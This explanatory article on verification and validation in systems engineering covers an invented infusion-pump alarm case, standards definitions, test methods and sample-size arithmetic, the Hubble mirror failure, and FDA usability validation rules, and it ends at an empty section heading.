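# Verification and validation in systems engineering, and the gap between them

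## What verification and validation mean

Verification and validation are two checks that engineers make on a system before they trust it. Verification compares the system with the technical specification its builders worked from, and validation compares it with the need it was meant to meet. Engineers use separate terms because a system can pass verification with accurate measurements and still be useless to the people who asked for it. However, the professions that use these terms most disagree on which term refers to which check.

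### An invented example: the infusion pump

In this invented example, a hospital uses infusion pumps, machines that push a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Pumps sometimes stop because a line kinks or a bag runs dry, and the hospital wants its nurses to notice. Engineers call this a stakeholder need, meaning something that the people who use a system, pay for it or live with its effects want to be true once it is in use. The hospital writes the need down as a requirement, a statement of a condition that must hold in the world. Here the requirement is that whenever a pump stops delivering a drug, a nurse on the ward must know within a minute.

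A factory cannot build a pump from that sentence, so the manufacturer's engineers decide what the pump itself should do and derive a specification, a technical statement written for the builder. It requires an alarm of at least 65 decibels, measured at one metre, within five seconds of the flow stopping. The specification does not mention nurses or the ward.

A test engineer blocks the drug line, starts a stopwatch and holds a sound meter one metre from the pump. The alarm starts after three seconds and measures 68 decibels, so the pump passes. Nothing is wrong with the test. The meter works, and anyone who repeats the measurement will get the same answer. The hospital then puts the pump in a side room ten metres from the nurses' station, and at the station nobody hears it. The arithmetic is simple enough. In open air the level of a small sound source falls by 20 × log₁₀(d) decibels between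 one metre and d metres. At ten metres that is a fall of 20, so 68 decibels become 48, and a closed door takes off more. (Corridor walls reflect some sound back, so the real figure would differ.)

The engineer with the sound meter carried out a verification, which is a check, with evidence, that a thing meets its specification. Nobody carried out a validation, which is a check, with evidence, that the thing meets the stakeholder need in its intended use and setting. The hospital learned that the pump did not meet the need when a patient was harmed. The gap is the difference between meeting the specification and meeting the need. In this case it arose because the specification used a measuring distance of one metre, which suits a test bench but is unrelated to where nurses sit.

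A nurse with a floor plan could have closed the gap before the manufacturer built anything. Someone had only to show her the line about 65 decibels at one metre and ask whether it would do. Engineers call this early check requirements validation: finding out, while the system is still on paper, whether the written requirements express the need. (Many of them would call the 65-decibel line a "system requirement", so in their usage the word "requirement" covers both the hospital's sentence and the manufacturer's. This causes trouble later.)

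The manufacturer had a reason to specify decibels instead of promising that nurses would notice: a tester in a factory could not show that such a promise had been met. Barry Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, quoted advice on this problem that W. A. Hosier had published in 1961 after work on American air-defence and missile-warning software. Hosier wanted contractors to think about how they would verify a program while they were still writing its specification, because it is easy to write one that nobody can ever show a program to meet. His example was a program that "shall satisfactorily process all input traffic". A decibel figure can be tested in a factory, but it leaves out the conditions on the ward.

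### The definitions in the standards

Engineers most often cite the definitions in two international standards. ISO 9000 is the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for quality management, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 sets out the processes in a system's life from conception to disposal. The Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), an online reference for the profession, collects the wording of these and other standards.

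SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)* defines verification as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The ISO 9000 definition of validation, given in SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, differs only in what the evidence must show, which is that the system fulfils the "requirements for a specific intended use or application". Neither definition requires the evidence to come from testing. A note in the *verification* entry of Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, also allows inspections, alternative calculations and document reviews.

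The distinction depends on two phrases that both contain the word "requirements". For the pump, the specified requirements are the 65 decibels, the one metre and the five seconds. The requirement for its intended use is that a nurse on this ward finds out. SEBoK inserts "(system)" before the word in one definition and "(stakeholder)" in the other, and notes that it does so for clarity, evidently because readers would otherwise miss the difference.

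The 2015 edition of 15288 is plainer. It defines verification as a set of activities that compares a system, or an element of one, with the characteristics it should have. Validation is the set of activities by which people gain confidence that the system can achieve its intended use "in the intended operational environment". For the pump, that environment includes the corridor, the door and the noise of a night shift, so tests on a quiet bench are not enough. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2023), which replaced the 2015 edition, lists transition between verification and validation. Transition is the move of the system into the place where people will use it. The committee expected projects to run the processes concurrently and more than once, rather than once each in the order listed.

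The 2023 edition also defines a requirement as a "statement which translates or expresses a need and its associated constraints and conditions", and that translation can be poor. It defines a stakeholder as anyone with a right, share, claim or interest in the system. The committee's examples include users, buyers, regulators and people whom the system affects for better or worse, and a note adds that stakeholders' interests can conflict. For example, a 90-decibel alarm might satisfy the nurses but make the ward unbearable for patients trying to sleep. A validator who refers to "the need" has therefore usually already decided whose need counts, or how to trade one person's against another's.

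The ISO 9000 definition of validation also has a weakness, because it refers to requirements, which are already a written version of the need. SEBoK glosses it as a question about customer and user needs "as stated and agreed". If the hospital had forgotten to state that one nurse covers two wards at night, a pump that met the stated requirement would count as validated, even though patients would still be left with their drug stopped. The Project Management Institute's definition, which SEBoK also reprints, leaves out requirements and refers directly to the needs of the customer and other stakeholders. That definition is harder to audit but closer to what people want from validation.

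Both standards have been revised since 2015, 15288 in 2023 and ISO 9000 in 2026, with the fifth edition of ISO's *Quality management* (2026). The ISO 9000 wording quoted above comes from the 2015 edition.

### Boehm's two questions

Engineers who can't quote ISO 9000 usually still know two questions: "Am I building the product right?" for verification, and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. The short descriptions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 are nearly the same. In the 2015 edition, verification shows that "the system was built right", and validation shows that "the right system was built".

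The questions come from Boehm, who was working at the American company TRW when he discussed the subject in a 1979 conference paper, *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications*. He returned to it in a 1984 *IEEE Software* article, *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*. Textbooks tend to credit the article, as GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* does. The questions are now repeated like proverbs. A set of course slides from Harvey Mudd College lists them under the heading "Sometimes heard..." and says they are "apparently due to" Boehm.

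People who quote the questions seldom quote the formal definitions from the same article. UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), another set of course slides, reproduces them. Verification determines whether the products of one development phase fulfil the requirements established in the previous phase. Validation evaluates the software at the end of development to ensure that it complies with the software requirements. By these definitions, both checks compare software with written requirements and differ mainly in timing.

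For the pump, the formal definition of validation gives a different answer from the question of whether it is the right product. An engineer who checks the finished pump against its written 65-decibel alarm requirement finds that it complies, and so has validated it by the formal definition. The same engineer would have to say that it is not the right product for the ward. The formal definition is not one person's mistake, since University of Bergamo's *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, a set of teaching notes, quotes almost the same wording from the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for grading how well organisations develop software. The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, the standard for software verification and validation, combines both meanings. Its definition of validation covers the requirements allocated to the software, solving the right problem, and meeting the intended use and user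 needs. The pump would satisfy the part about allocated requirements and fail the part about user needs.

The questions are a better guide than the formal definitions to what Boehm thought engineers owed their customers. In *Software Engineering*, Boehm argued that people who turn an arbitrary specification into a correct program are "not discharging our full responsibility as software engineers". He said they must also help develop a suitable specification and make sure the result is useful. He mentioned an order-processing project whose team did a beautiful job of structured programming but spent too little effort deciding what the whole system should be. The finished system was slower, more error-prone and more frustrating than the cumbersome manual procedure it replaced. Boehm did not name the project or give figures for it, so the story illustrates his point but cannot show how common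 such failures were.

Still, the questions are flawed because they don't include a standard to judge against. "Building the product right" has to mean right by some standard, and engineers have used several different ones.

### Where usage conflicts

SEBoK's own article *System Validation*, by Faisandier and Adcock, says that validating a design means demonstrating that it satisfies its system requirements. In a table in the same article, verification compares a system with its design, and validation compares it with the system requirements, with stakeholder requirements added in brackets. Their system requirements are stakeholder requirements translated into the supplier's language, in other words the specification. To most people, checking a pump against its specification is verification.

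Under the table's definitions, an engineer who opens the pump's case and finds the loudspeaker and drive voltage specified in the design drawing has verified the pump. An engineer who measures 68 decibels against the required 65 has validated it. But SEBoK's own glossary defines verification as evidence that a system fulfils its system requirements, so the same sound-meter reading is validation under the table and verification under the glossary.

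Faisandier and Adcock's usage has some basis in their table, which pairs verification with a "glass box" view, in which the engineer looks at how the system runs inside, and validation with a "black box" view, in which the engineer applies inputs and watches for the expected effect. Measuring an alarm from outside fits the black box view. They note that the table's entries may vary with context. But later in the article they describe validation as showing that a product fulfils its intended use, and they call confusion between verification and validation "a common issue". Their differing descriptions of validation make some of that confusion understandable.

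Civil aviation engineers use the two terms differently. Under ARP4754, SAE International's guideline for developing civil aircraft and their systems, they validate requirements by establishing that the requirements are correct and complete, and they verify an implementation by establishing that it meets them. Kuehl and Hawker's *Requirements Validation* teaches the same distinction to software students at the Rochester Institute of Technology. In this usage, a team can truthfully report that it has validated a pump's requirements before any pump exists, but a hospital buyer who reads "validated" in a brochure will probably assume that nurses have tried the pump on a ward.

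NASA engineers use "validation" more broadly than airliner engineers do. In one of NASA's examples of validating a finished product, a pilot performs flight tasks in a cockpit mock-up or simulator to check that the controls can be read in low light. An airliner engineer might run the same test to check whether the written lighting requirement is right, rather than to check the product. In NASA's software handbook, validation covers both whether stakeholders agree that the requirements are correct and whether the product will fulfil them.

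People who build computer simulations have a third usage. They verify a simulation by checking that the code solves the modeller's equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with measurements of the real world. Suppose an acoustician writes a program to predict how loud the pump's alarm will be around the ward. She can verify the code by running an open-air case, where the answer should be 48 decibels at ten metres. She validates the model by measuring the sound level along the corridor and checking that the readings match its predictions. The model can pass this test even if it predicts that nobody at the nurses' station will hear the alarm, so a report could correctly state "we validated the alarm model" when the alarm itself does not work.

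Some computer scientists use the word verification only for mathematical methods. The Harvey Mudd slides define it as the use of formal techniques and tools to assess a product against its specification. A glossary by Squoring, a software company, quotes another joint ISO standard that defines verification as "formal proof of program correctness". That definition excludes physical measurements, such as a sound meter reading. According to the slides, "the terminology is not standardized", and some people say verification when they mean validation or testing.

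Most attempts to clarify the terms require people to be more specific when they use them. Pezze and Young's textbook on software testing places validation at both ends of a project. Analysts compare the overall specification with actual needs at the start and validate the final code at the end, while verification covers the steps between one level of description and the next. A diagram from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, pairs a verification and a validation with each of the requirements, the design and the finished system. An engineer therefore has to say "design validation" or "system validation" rather than just "validation", which helps if everyone in the conversation knows the scheme.

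### The safe question

Asking what the checker compared the output with is safer than relying on the words "verified" and "validated". Snoderly and Faisandier write in *System Verification* that the two processes differ mainly in the references used and in how one judges whether a result is acceptable. They list confusion between the two among the major pitfalls, because it leads developers to take the wrong reference. The question addresses that error directly. For example, a hospital learns very little from a supplier who writes "alarm verified and validated", but it learns what it needs to know if the supplier says that the engineers compared the alarm with a figure of 65 decibels at one metre.

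Asking what a result was compared against also reveals a mistake that definitions alone would miss. Suppose the manufacturer measures 68 decibels in June and files the result under verification, then repeats the measurement in September with the customer present and files it under validation. Both measurements were compared with the same figure, so the second only repeated the verification, even though the customer was there.

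The plainest convention is to keep ISO's split and Boehm's questions together. Verification compares a thing with its specification, and validation compares it with the need. A specification is a document that an engineer can lay beside the pump, but a need is not, so whoever validates the pump has to use a stand-in for it, such as a night-time trial on the ward or the nurses' judgment. When someone reports comparing the pump with the need, a reader still has to ask whose need it was and how the checker knew.

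The same question applies when AI systems hand work to one another. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that takes actions, such as searching files or running code, over many steps towards a goal. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and passes the parts to other agents, called subagents, which return their results. The orchestrator's instructions to a subagent are called the brief, and they serve as the subagent's specification. The need belongs to whoever made the original request. Suppose that a hospital manager asks an orchestrator whether nurses can hear the pump alarms, and the orchestrator briefs a subagent to list the decibel rating of every pump. The subagent meets its brief by returning an accurate list, but the manager still does not know whether the nurses can hear the alarms.

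## How a verification check works

Engineers follow the same steps whether they are verifying a pump, a drawing or a piece of software. According to Snoderly and Faisandier, an engineer first defines the check by choosing the item to verify and the reference that determines the expected result. She then obtains a result, compares it with the expected one and judges how correct the item is.

For the pump alarm, the item is one finished pump with a serial number and a known software version. The reference is the line requiring at least 65 decibels at one metre. The expected result is a reading of at least 67, because the sound meter can be wrong by two decibels either way and a reading of 66 might come from a pump that produces only 64. The engineer writes this figure down before the test so that she can't decide afterwards that 66 is close enough. She then blocks the drug line, reads 68 and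 records a pass.

A check can fail because the pump does not meet its specification or because something went wrong with the procedure. NASA's *Product Verification*, part of the agency's systems engineering handbook, advises engineers who see a discrepancy to stop, write a report, and then work out the cause, if possible while the equipment is still set up. If the remedy changes the product, they may have to plan and run the check again.

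Engineers can also verify documents. To verify a requirement, for example, they check that it is unambiguous, feasible and consistent with the others. Snoderly and Faisandier justify this checking with unnamed studies showing that trained people make one to three errors an hour at best. If a team waits for a finished pump before checking anything, many hours of errors will have built up.

### Choosing a method

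In a test, such as blocking the line and reading a meter, the engineer operates the item under controlled conditions and measures what it does. Tests suit any requirement stated as a number, but NASA describes testing as the most resource-intensive method, and it requires a built product or at least a prototype. Snoderly and Faisandier count relying on tests alone as a major pitfall, because cheaper methods can find faults while the product is still being designed.

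Inspection is the simplest verification method. The engineer looks at the item, or measures it with simple gauges, without operating it. NASA's example is checking that a safety pin has the required red flag with the words "Remove Before Flight". In analysis, the engineer calculates or simulates what the item will do, usually because a realistic test would be impossible or too expensive. The strictest form of analysis is mathematical proof.

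Demonstration falls between inspection and test. Someone uses the product and an observer notes whether it works, without gathering detailed data. To verify a requirement that a pilot be able to reach every control, NASA's engineers can seat a pilot in a cockpit mock-up and watch. They also use mock-ups for validation, so the equipment alone does not show whether a check is verification or validation.

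In verification by similarity, engineers rely on evidence about an older item instead of checking the new one. Snoderly and Faisandier allow this only if the two items are alike in design, manufacture and use, the older one passed checks at least as strict as those the new one requires, and the new one will work in conditions no harsher than the older one's. Moving a proven loudspeaker into a pump with a thicker case fails the first condition. Similarity is tempting because it is cheap, and The Aerospace Corporation's *Requirements Development*, guidance for space programmes, requires teams to justify it in writing by the preliminary design review, a formal checkpoint early in design.

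The last method is sampling. A factory that makes ten thousand pumps can measure some of them and draw a conclusion about the rest, provided it sets the sample size and tolerance. NASA, which builds far fewer units of each design, verifies the design once and then runs a smaller set of "acceptance" checks on every unit it intends to fly, to check the workmanship.

Lists of methods vary. Snoderly and Faisandier have all six, while NASA has four and treats similarity as a kind of analysis.

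### The verification matrix

A product may have thousands of specified requirements, and engineers track the checks in a table called a verification matrix. NASA's *Requirements Verification Matrix* has a row for every statement containing the word "shall", with its unique identifier and source document. Engineers should choose a verification method for each row while they are still writing the requirements. Snoderly and Faisandier's version also records the item, the stage at which the check takes place, and the expected and obtained results.

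The pump's alarm requirement needs two rows because it specifies both a loudness and a delay. INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023) recommends one characteristic per statement because, if the alarm is loud enough but late, it is unclear whether the pump met the requirement as a whole. The third row below comes from another line in the invented specification, about mains power failure.

| Identifier | What the pump shall do | Item | Method | Expected result | Obtained result | Status |
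|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALARM-1 | Sound an alarm of at least 65 decibels at one metre | Finished pump | Test | Meter reads at least 67 decibels | 68 decibels | Pass |
| ALARM-2 | Start the alarm within five seconds of the flow stopping | Finished pump | Test | Stopwatch reads at most 4.5 seconds | 3 seconds | Pass |
| ALARM-3 | Keep the alarm sounding for at least 30 minutes on battery power | Circuit design | Analysis | Calculation gives at least 30 minutes | 150 minutes | Pass |

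The 150 minutes come from dividing a battery capacity of 2 ampere-hours by a current of 0.8 amperes, which gives 2.5 hours. The calculation assumes a new battery, and old batteries hold less charge. A reviewer who sees "analysis" in the row knows to ask about that. But a reviewer won't find a row in the matrix about the nurses' station, because the rows come from the specification, which does not mention one.

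### What makes a specification verifiable

A requirement passes INCOSE's test if an engineer could show, to the satisfaction of whoever approves the system, that the system meets it. To pass, a requirement about what a system does has to state the function, how well the system must perform it, and under what conditions. NASA's checklist *How to Write a Good Requirement* includes the question of whether there is any way to measure compliance. It also lists words to avoid, including "safe", "adequate" and "user-friendly". Two honest testers could disagree about whether a pump is user-friendly, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

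A requirement that includes a number can still be hard to verify. One of INCOSE's examples of a bad requirement is a pumping station that must maintain a flow of 100 litres per second for 30 minutes. No station delivers exactly 100, so a tester would not know whether 97 was a pass. The improved version allows 10 either way and makes 30 minutes a minimum. Instruments must also be able to measure the figure. Partly for that reason, INCOSE rejects a limit of one part per trillion for arsenic in drinking water and replaces it with the US regulator's limit of ten parts per billion.

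INCOSE then questions its improved requirement for the pumping station. The owner may have wanted water for as long as the station was running, which could be days. If so, the new requirement is easy to verify but still wrong.

In another of their examples, an aircraft manufacturer's management might ask for "class-leading comfort". INCOSE accepts that as a statement of need, which developers can turn into seat dimensions and leg length. Anyone with a tape measure can verify those, but a passenger can still be uncomfortable in a seat with the right dimensions. The developers could instead specify that a certain share of passengers must rate the seat comfortable after a six-hour trial. That is also measurable, but it takes volunteers and time, and the developers get the result only after the seat has been built.

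The pump's manufacturer could similarly have specified that nine out of ten nurses at a station ten metres away must notice the alarm within a minute during a night shift. This is verifiable and much closer to what the hospital wanted. But testing it requires a ward and a night shift, whereas testing for 65 decibels at one metre requires a sound meter. This difference pushes engineers towards quantities that are easy to measure, though they can resist if someone will pay for the harder measurement.

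### How many runs are enough

One successful test shows that a pump's alarm can work. Suppose the specification requires the alarm to work at least 99% of the time when the flow stops. The engineer blocks the line repeatedly, and the alarm never fails. She needs to know how many runs are enough to verify the requirement.

Let R be the reliability she wants to show, here 0.99. If the pump's true reliability were exactly R, the chance of n successes in a row would be R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A worse pump would have a smaller chance. She wants this chance to be small, so that a pump which isn't good enough would probably have failed at least once. If she wants confidence C, here 0.95, she needs Rⁿ to be no more than 1 − C, or 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

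n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

With these figures n is 298.07, so she needs 299 runs without a failure. At the same confidence, showing 90% reliability takes only 29 runs and showing 99.9% takes 2,995, so each extra nine multiplies the number of runs by about ten.

The 95% means that a pump with a reliability below 99% would get through all 299 runs less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the pump has a 95% chance of being reliable. A pump that works 99.9% of the time still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 runs, and so of failing the plan. A manufacturer can allow for one failure, but only if it plans for 473 runs from the start.

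The formula assumes that the runs are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chance of success in the next. If the engineer uses the same warm pump all afternoon, and its alarm fails only after the pump has been switched off overnight, the evidence from 299 successes is closer to that from a single success. The problem is worse with software, because a program that always gives the same output for the same input will get the same result on all 299 runs of an identical test.

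The formula also assumes that test conditions represent conditions in use. Pumps on a ward run on old batteries, deliver thick drugs and have lines that kink halfway instead of closing completely. If the engineer always clamps the line shut, her 99% reliability figure applies only to fully closed lines, and extra runs won't show whether the alarm detects partial kinks. Engineers often find this the harder assumption to satisfy, because they have to know how people will use the product before they can reproduce that use in a test.

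### How a pass can mislead

A product can pass every check in its matrix and still fail to meet its specification. This can happen when the customer receives something different from what the engineer tested. Suppose she measures a pump in June and the factory switches to a cheaper loudspeaker in July. Her result of 68 decibels stays in the matrix, but it describes a pump that is no longer sold. NASA's rule that a design needs verifying only once holds as long as the design doesn't change. The agency's engineers have a saying, "Test as you fly, and fly as you test", and where possible they run the final end-to-end tests on the actual flight hardware, set up as it will fly.

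The number of possible combinations is another problem. If a pump has ten settings with four possible values each, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or 1,048,576. At one minute each, testing them all would take about two years of continuous work. Engineers can cover every pair of values in a few dozen well-chosen runs, but those runs may miss a fault that occurs only when three settings have particular values. Snoderly and Faisandier conclude that a team has to choose its checks according to risk and justify the choice. They also advise teams to stop when they reach a planned level of coverage, rather than when the money runs out.

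Even a well-chosen run is useless if nobody can tell a good result from a bad one. Software engineers use the term test oracle for whatever decides whether a result counts as a pass. For the pump, it might be a script that compares the meter reading with 67. If a programmer types 76 by swapping the digits, the good pump fails and somebody investigates. If the programmer types 57, every pump that reads 60 passes and nobody has a reason to investigate. Repeating the test 299 times with the wrong threshold only increases confidence in the wrong answer. Flawed tests can let faulty AI-written code pass in the same way.

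### The Hubble mirror

The Hubble Space Telescope is the best-known case of a faulty measuring device. NASA launched it in April 1990 and announced two months later that it could not focus properly. The specification called for 70% of a star's light to fall within a circle of radius 0.1 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but the actual radius was 0.7 arcseconds. The investigating board's report, *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (NASA, 1990), traced the blur to the 2.4-metre main mirror. Its manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had polished it too flat towards the edge, an error ten times the specified tolerance.

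Opticians shape a mirror by measuring it, polishing away a little glass and measuring again. They stop when the measuring device shows no error, so any fault in the device ends up in the glass. Hubble's mirror has a more complicated curve than a sphere, which makes it harder to test. Perkin-Elmer measured it with a reflective null corrector, which shapes a beam of light so that a mirror with the right curve looks like a sphere to the optician. The corrector consisted of two small mirrors and a lens, and the spacing between them had to be correct to a hundredth of a millimetre.

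The lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place, 130 times the allowance. Perkin-Elmer's staff had set its position using a metal rod of known length, and they located the end of the rod by reflecting light off it. A cap over the end had a small hole to keep the beam centred and a coating to stop the cap from reflecting. Some of the coating had broken away beside the hole, and the light seems to have bounced off the bare patch, 1.3 millimetres from the end of the rod. When the staff tried to move the lens to the position they had measured, the adjusting screws could not move it far enough, so the staff added spacers.

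The board was sure about the lens because Perkin-Elmer had kept the device untouched and investigators could measure it. It was less sure about the cap. Investigators reproduced the mistake in a laboratory and found it easy to make, but they could not find the records from the time, and they called it only the most likely cause.

This device measured the finished mirror as better than the contract required. The comparison was accurate, but the staff had compared the mirror with the wrong shape.

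Two other instruments had shown the error. The first, an inverse null corrector, imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror so that staff could align the main device. Instead of a clean pattern, it showed the distortion that later blurred Hubble's images, and Perkin-Elmer's staff blamed the inverse corrector. They used the second, an older type of null corrector made only of lenses, to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror. It also showed the distortion, but they discounted the result because they thought this corrector was less precise than the main device. Lew Allen, who chaired the board, told reporters that senior staff had attributed the contrary data to faulty test equipment (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

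Both instruments were accurate enough to reveal the error in the mirror, though the staff were right that neither could confirm the mirror's shape to the precision they needed, about a hundredth of a wavelength of light. The error was about 0.4 of a wavelength, and the board found that the lens-only device was accurate to 0.02 and the inverse corrector to 0.14.

Perkin-Elmer had also left out a step of the verification action. Most of its optical test procedures did not specify the expected results, and inexperienced staff could not recognise a bad result. NASA had accepted the company's plan to rely on a single device. Its designers had meant the spacings to be measurable at any time, but the longest rod no longer fitted once the staff had assembled the device, and nobody measured the spacings again.

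A test of the whole telescope at full accuracy would have cost about as much as its optical assembly, and managers saw little point in a less accurate test. The board thought a less accurate test could have caught an error this large. NASA had also paid Eastman Kodak to make a backup mirror using different test methods, but nobody used those methods to check the telescope's mirror. The project was far over budget and under threat of cancellation at the time. Some technical staff in the division that made the mirror were deeply worried by the conflicting data, but the board found no sign that anyone had formally raised these concerns outside the division.

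## How a validation check works

Better verification would have caught the fault in Hubble's mirror, but validation is needed to catch a product that meets its specification without meeting the need. Validation follows the same steps as verification. Faisandier and Adcock add a last step, in which the engineer decides whether the degree of compliance is acceptable for how people will use the item.

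Tartal's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, a training presentation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives an invented example of verification and validation on one product. A company designs a portable medical device and specifies a weight of three pounds, give or take one. During a design review, the team realises that lifeguards and the Coast Guard will carry the device at sea with other equipment. The team adds a requirement that the device fit into the Coast Guard's standard emergency bag, then carries out both checks.

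| | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The device | Production units of the device |
| Reference | The specified size and weight, including the fit in the bag | Crews' need to have the device with them without it weighing them down |
| Setting | Sample bags that the team obtained | Bags in service at several Coast Guard locations |
| Who handles the device | The development team | Coast Guard personnel |
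| Result | It fits in the packed bag and adds two to four pounds | Crews call the extra weight negligible and say they need the device in the bag |
| Decision | Pass or fail | Whether the crews' opinion is good enough |

The crews' answers validate the device's portability. They don't show that it works during a rescue, which would take another trial.

The setting for a validation check should resemble ordinary use. NASA's *Product Validation*, part of the agency's systems engineering handbook, distinguishes validation from qualification testing, which exposes a product to the worst conditions it must survive. A device could survive a week in salt water and still be awkward to get out of its bag. NASA also wants the people in a validation check to have the right physical size, skills, training, clothing and tools, and to be actual users where possible. An engineer with bare hands may not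 notice that a catch is impossible to open in wet gloves.

The two checks differ most in the last row of the table. Snoderly and Faisandier describe the comparison in verification as generally binary, whereas validation may require a value judgement. "Negligible" is an opinion, and somebody has to decide what to do if one crew in ten disagrees. The team can fix the required share of satisfied crews before the trial, but choosing that share is also a judgement.

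Engineers usually correct a product that fails verification, but if it fails validation, they may have to change the requirements, because the product may already meet them. NASA's engineers take a failed validation back to the customer, which may lead to a redesign, a compromise or cancellation.

### Forms of validation

The cheapest validation check is usually a requirements review, in which engineers check the written requirements with stakeholders before anyone builds anything. But people find it hard to picture a product from a list of requirements, so NASA suggests also writing an operational concept, which describes how people will use the system. A nurse may see the problem sooner in a description of a night shift than in a decibel figure.

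People can try a prototype while changes are still cheap. FDA's 2016 guidance for manufacturers, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, allows participants to think aloud at this stage, so that designers hear where they get confused. A prototype can reveal a misleading button or a missing step, but not faults introduced later, when the factory builds the product.

Engineers can also simulate the product, its surroundings or both to try out conditions that would be too rare or dangerous to stage. With a computer model, they can do this before the product is built. The result depends on what the modeller thought to include. For example, if a model of a hospital ward leaves out the doors, it won't show that a closed door muffles an alarm.

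In a user trial, intended users work with the final design in realistic conditions. The FDA calls its version human factors validation testing, and expects participants to perform every critical task, meaning any task that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or skipped. The organisers should reproduce dim light, distractions and competing alarms where these matter. Participants may no longer think aloud, as they might have in earlier tests, because people don't do that at work. They may consult the manual, but nobody should tell them to. The manufacturer's employees should not take part, and some time should pass between training and the trial, because people forget what they have learned.

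Customers often run an acceptance test before they take delivery. Faisandier and Adcock recommend that users run it under their own local conditions, which can reveal, for example, that a product suits hospitals in general but not the one buying it.

An operational trial tests the complete system in its real environment, where it has to fit in with other equipment and people's routines. The US defence department runs these trials on weapons. *Validation*, from the department's training university, DAU, describes testing whether a system is effective, suitable and able to survive under operationally realistic conditions, typically with independent testers in charge. Such trials come late, are expensive and can put people at risk. The FDA wants manufacturers to complete simulated trials before they test a device in actual use.

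Monitoring after release is the only form of validation that covers everyone who uses the product, for as long as they use it. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a user ignores a genuine overheating warning because the device has given so many false ones. Such distrust can take weeks to develop, so a trial lasting an afternoon could easily miss it. But a problem found through monitoring may already have harmed someone.

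### What fifteen users can find

FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. A test of that size could reveal another of the guidance's hypothetical errors, in which American users enter a patient's weight in pounds into a device that accepts only kilograms. A 70-kilogram patient would be entered as 154 kilograms and could receive more than twice the right dose of a drug dosed by body weight.

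Suppose that a share p of nurses would make this mistake. As with repeated test runs, if the n participants act independently, the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one makes the mistake, so that an observer can see it, is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one nurse in ten would make the mistake, the chance that none of the 15 does so is 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. The trial reveals the problem about 79% of the time. Rarer problems are much harder to find:

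| Share of users affected | Chance that 15 participants reveal it | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |

By the same formula, a trial in which 15 participants make no mistakes lets a manufacturer rule out, at 95% confidence, only problems that affect more than about 18% of users.

Even when the problem appears, the team may mistake it for one participant's carelessness. If p is 10%, exactly one of the 15 participants makes the mistake in about 34% of trials. FDA asks manufacturers to interview participants about every error to find out how it happened. It does not set a pass rate, because the purpose of the trial is to find the part of the design that caused the error and decide whether to change it.

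The formula also assumes that every participant has the same chance of making the mistake. FDA notes that real users differ in knowledge, ability and experience, and considers a formula for the correct sample size extremely difficult to develop. Suppose that new nurses make up a quarter of the staff, and that 40% of them would type pounds but no experienced nurse would. The overall share is still 10%. A test with 15 randomly chosen nurses would reveal the problem 79% of the time, but a test with 15 experienced nurses never would, and one with 15 new nurses almost always would. The choice of participants can therefore matter more than their number, which is a good reason to recruit 15 from each group.

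For evidence that 15 is enough, FDA relies on a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, who had 60 people with varying computer experience use the same software. She looked at how many of the known problems smaller samples would have found. Samples of 15 found 97% on average and 90% at worst. Samples of five averaged 86%, but the worst found only 55%. The study covered one piece of software, and any problem that none of the 60 people met would not have been counted. A sample size that finds 97% of known problems on average can also still have a poor chance of finding a particular rare one. FDA calls 15 a practical minimum, which seems fair.

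Manufacturers can test rare situations without recruiting hundreds of people. If a battery dies once in a thousand uses, the organisers can install a dead battery for every participant and watch all 15 try to replace it. This doesn't help with rare kinds of user, whom the manufacturer has to identify beforehand.

### Medical devices after the 2026 change of rules

US law requires manufacturers to validate the design of most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. Tartal traces the rule to a study of voluntary recalls between 1983 and 1989, in which the FDA estimated that adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of them. Congress authorised such controls in 1990, and they took effect in 1997.

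On 2 February 2026, FDA replaced its 1997 regulation with one that incorporates ISO 13485:2016, the international standard for quality management at device manufacturers. FDA calls the old and new requirements "substantially similar" in its FAQ, *Quality Management System Regulation*. The design rules apply to all devices in the higher-risk classes, II and III, and to a few in class I, including any automated with software (eCFR, *Requirements for a quality management system*, as of 6 October 2026).

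The standard covers verification in clause 7.3.6 and validation in clause 7.3.7. For validation, Tartal tells manufacturers to write down their methods, acceptance criteria and statistical techniques, use units representative of the final product, and finish before release. The regulation still uses the definitions in the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, not the 2026 edition.

The advice about 15 participants is guidance, so manufacturers may depart from it if they can meet the law another way. A revised edition, FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), came out in August. Research Collective, a consultancy, lists three changes: updated definitions, a shorter section on documentation, and the removal of a template for reports. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the expectations for validation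 testing as fundamentally unchanged, so the minimum of 15 appears to stand.

FDA does not expect every application to include a user trial. Under separate guidance from May 2026, a manufacturer whose new device has no critical tasks can explain why it has none (FDA Law Blog, *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, 2026). Applications in the most demanding category should include a full report with validation testing.

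### Why validation is harder than verification

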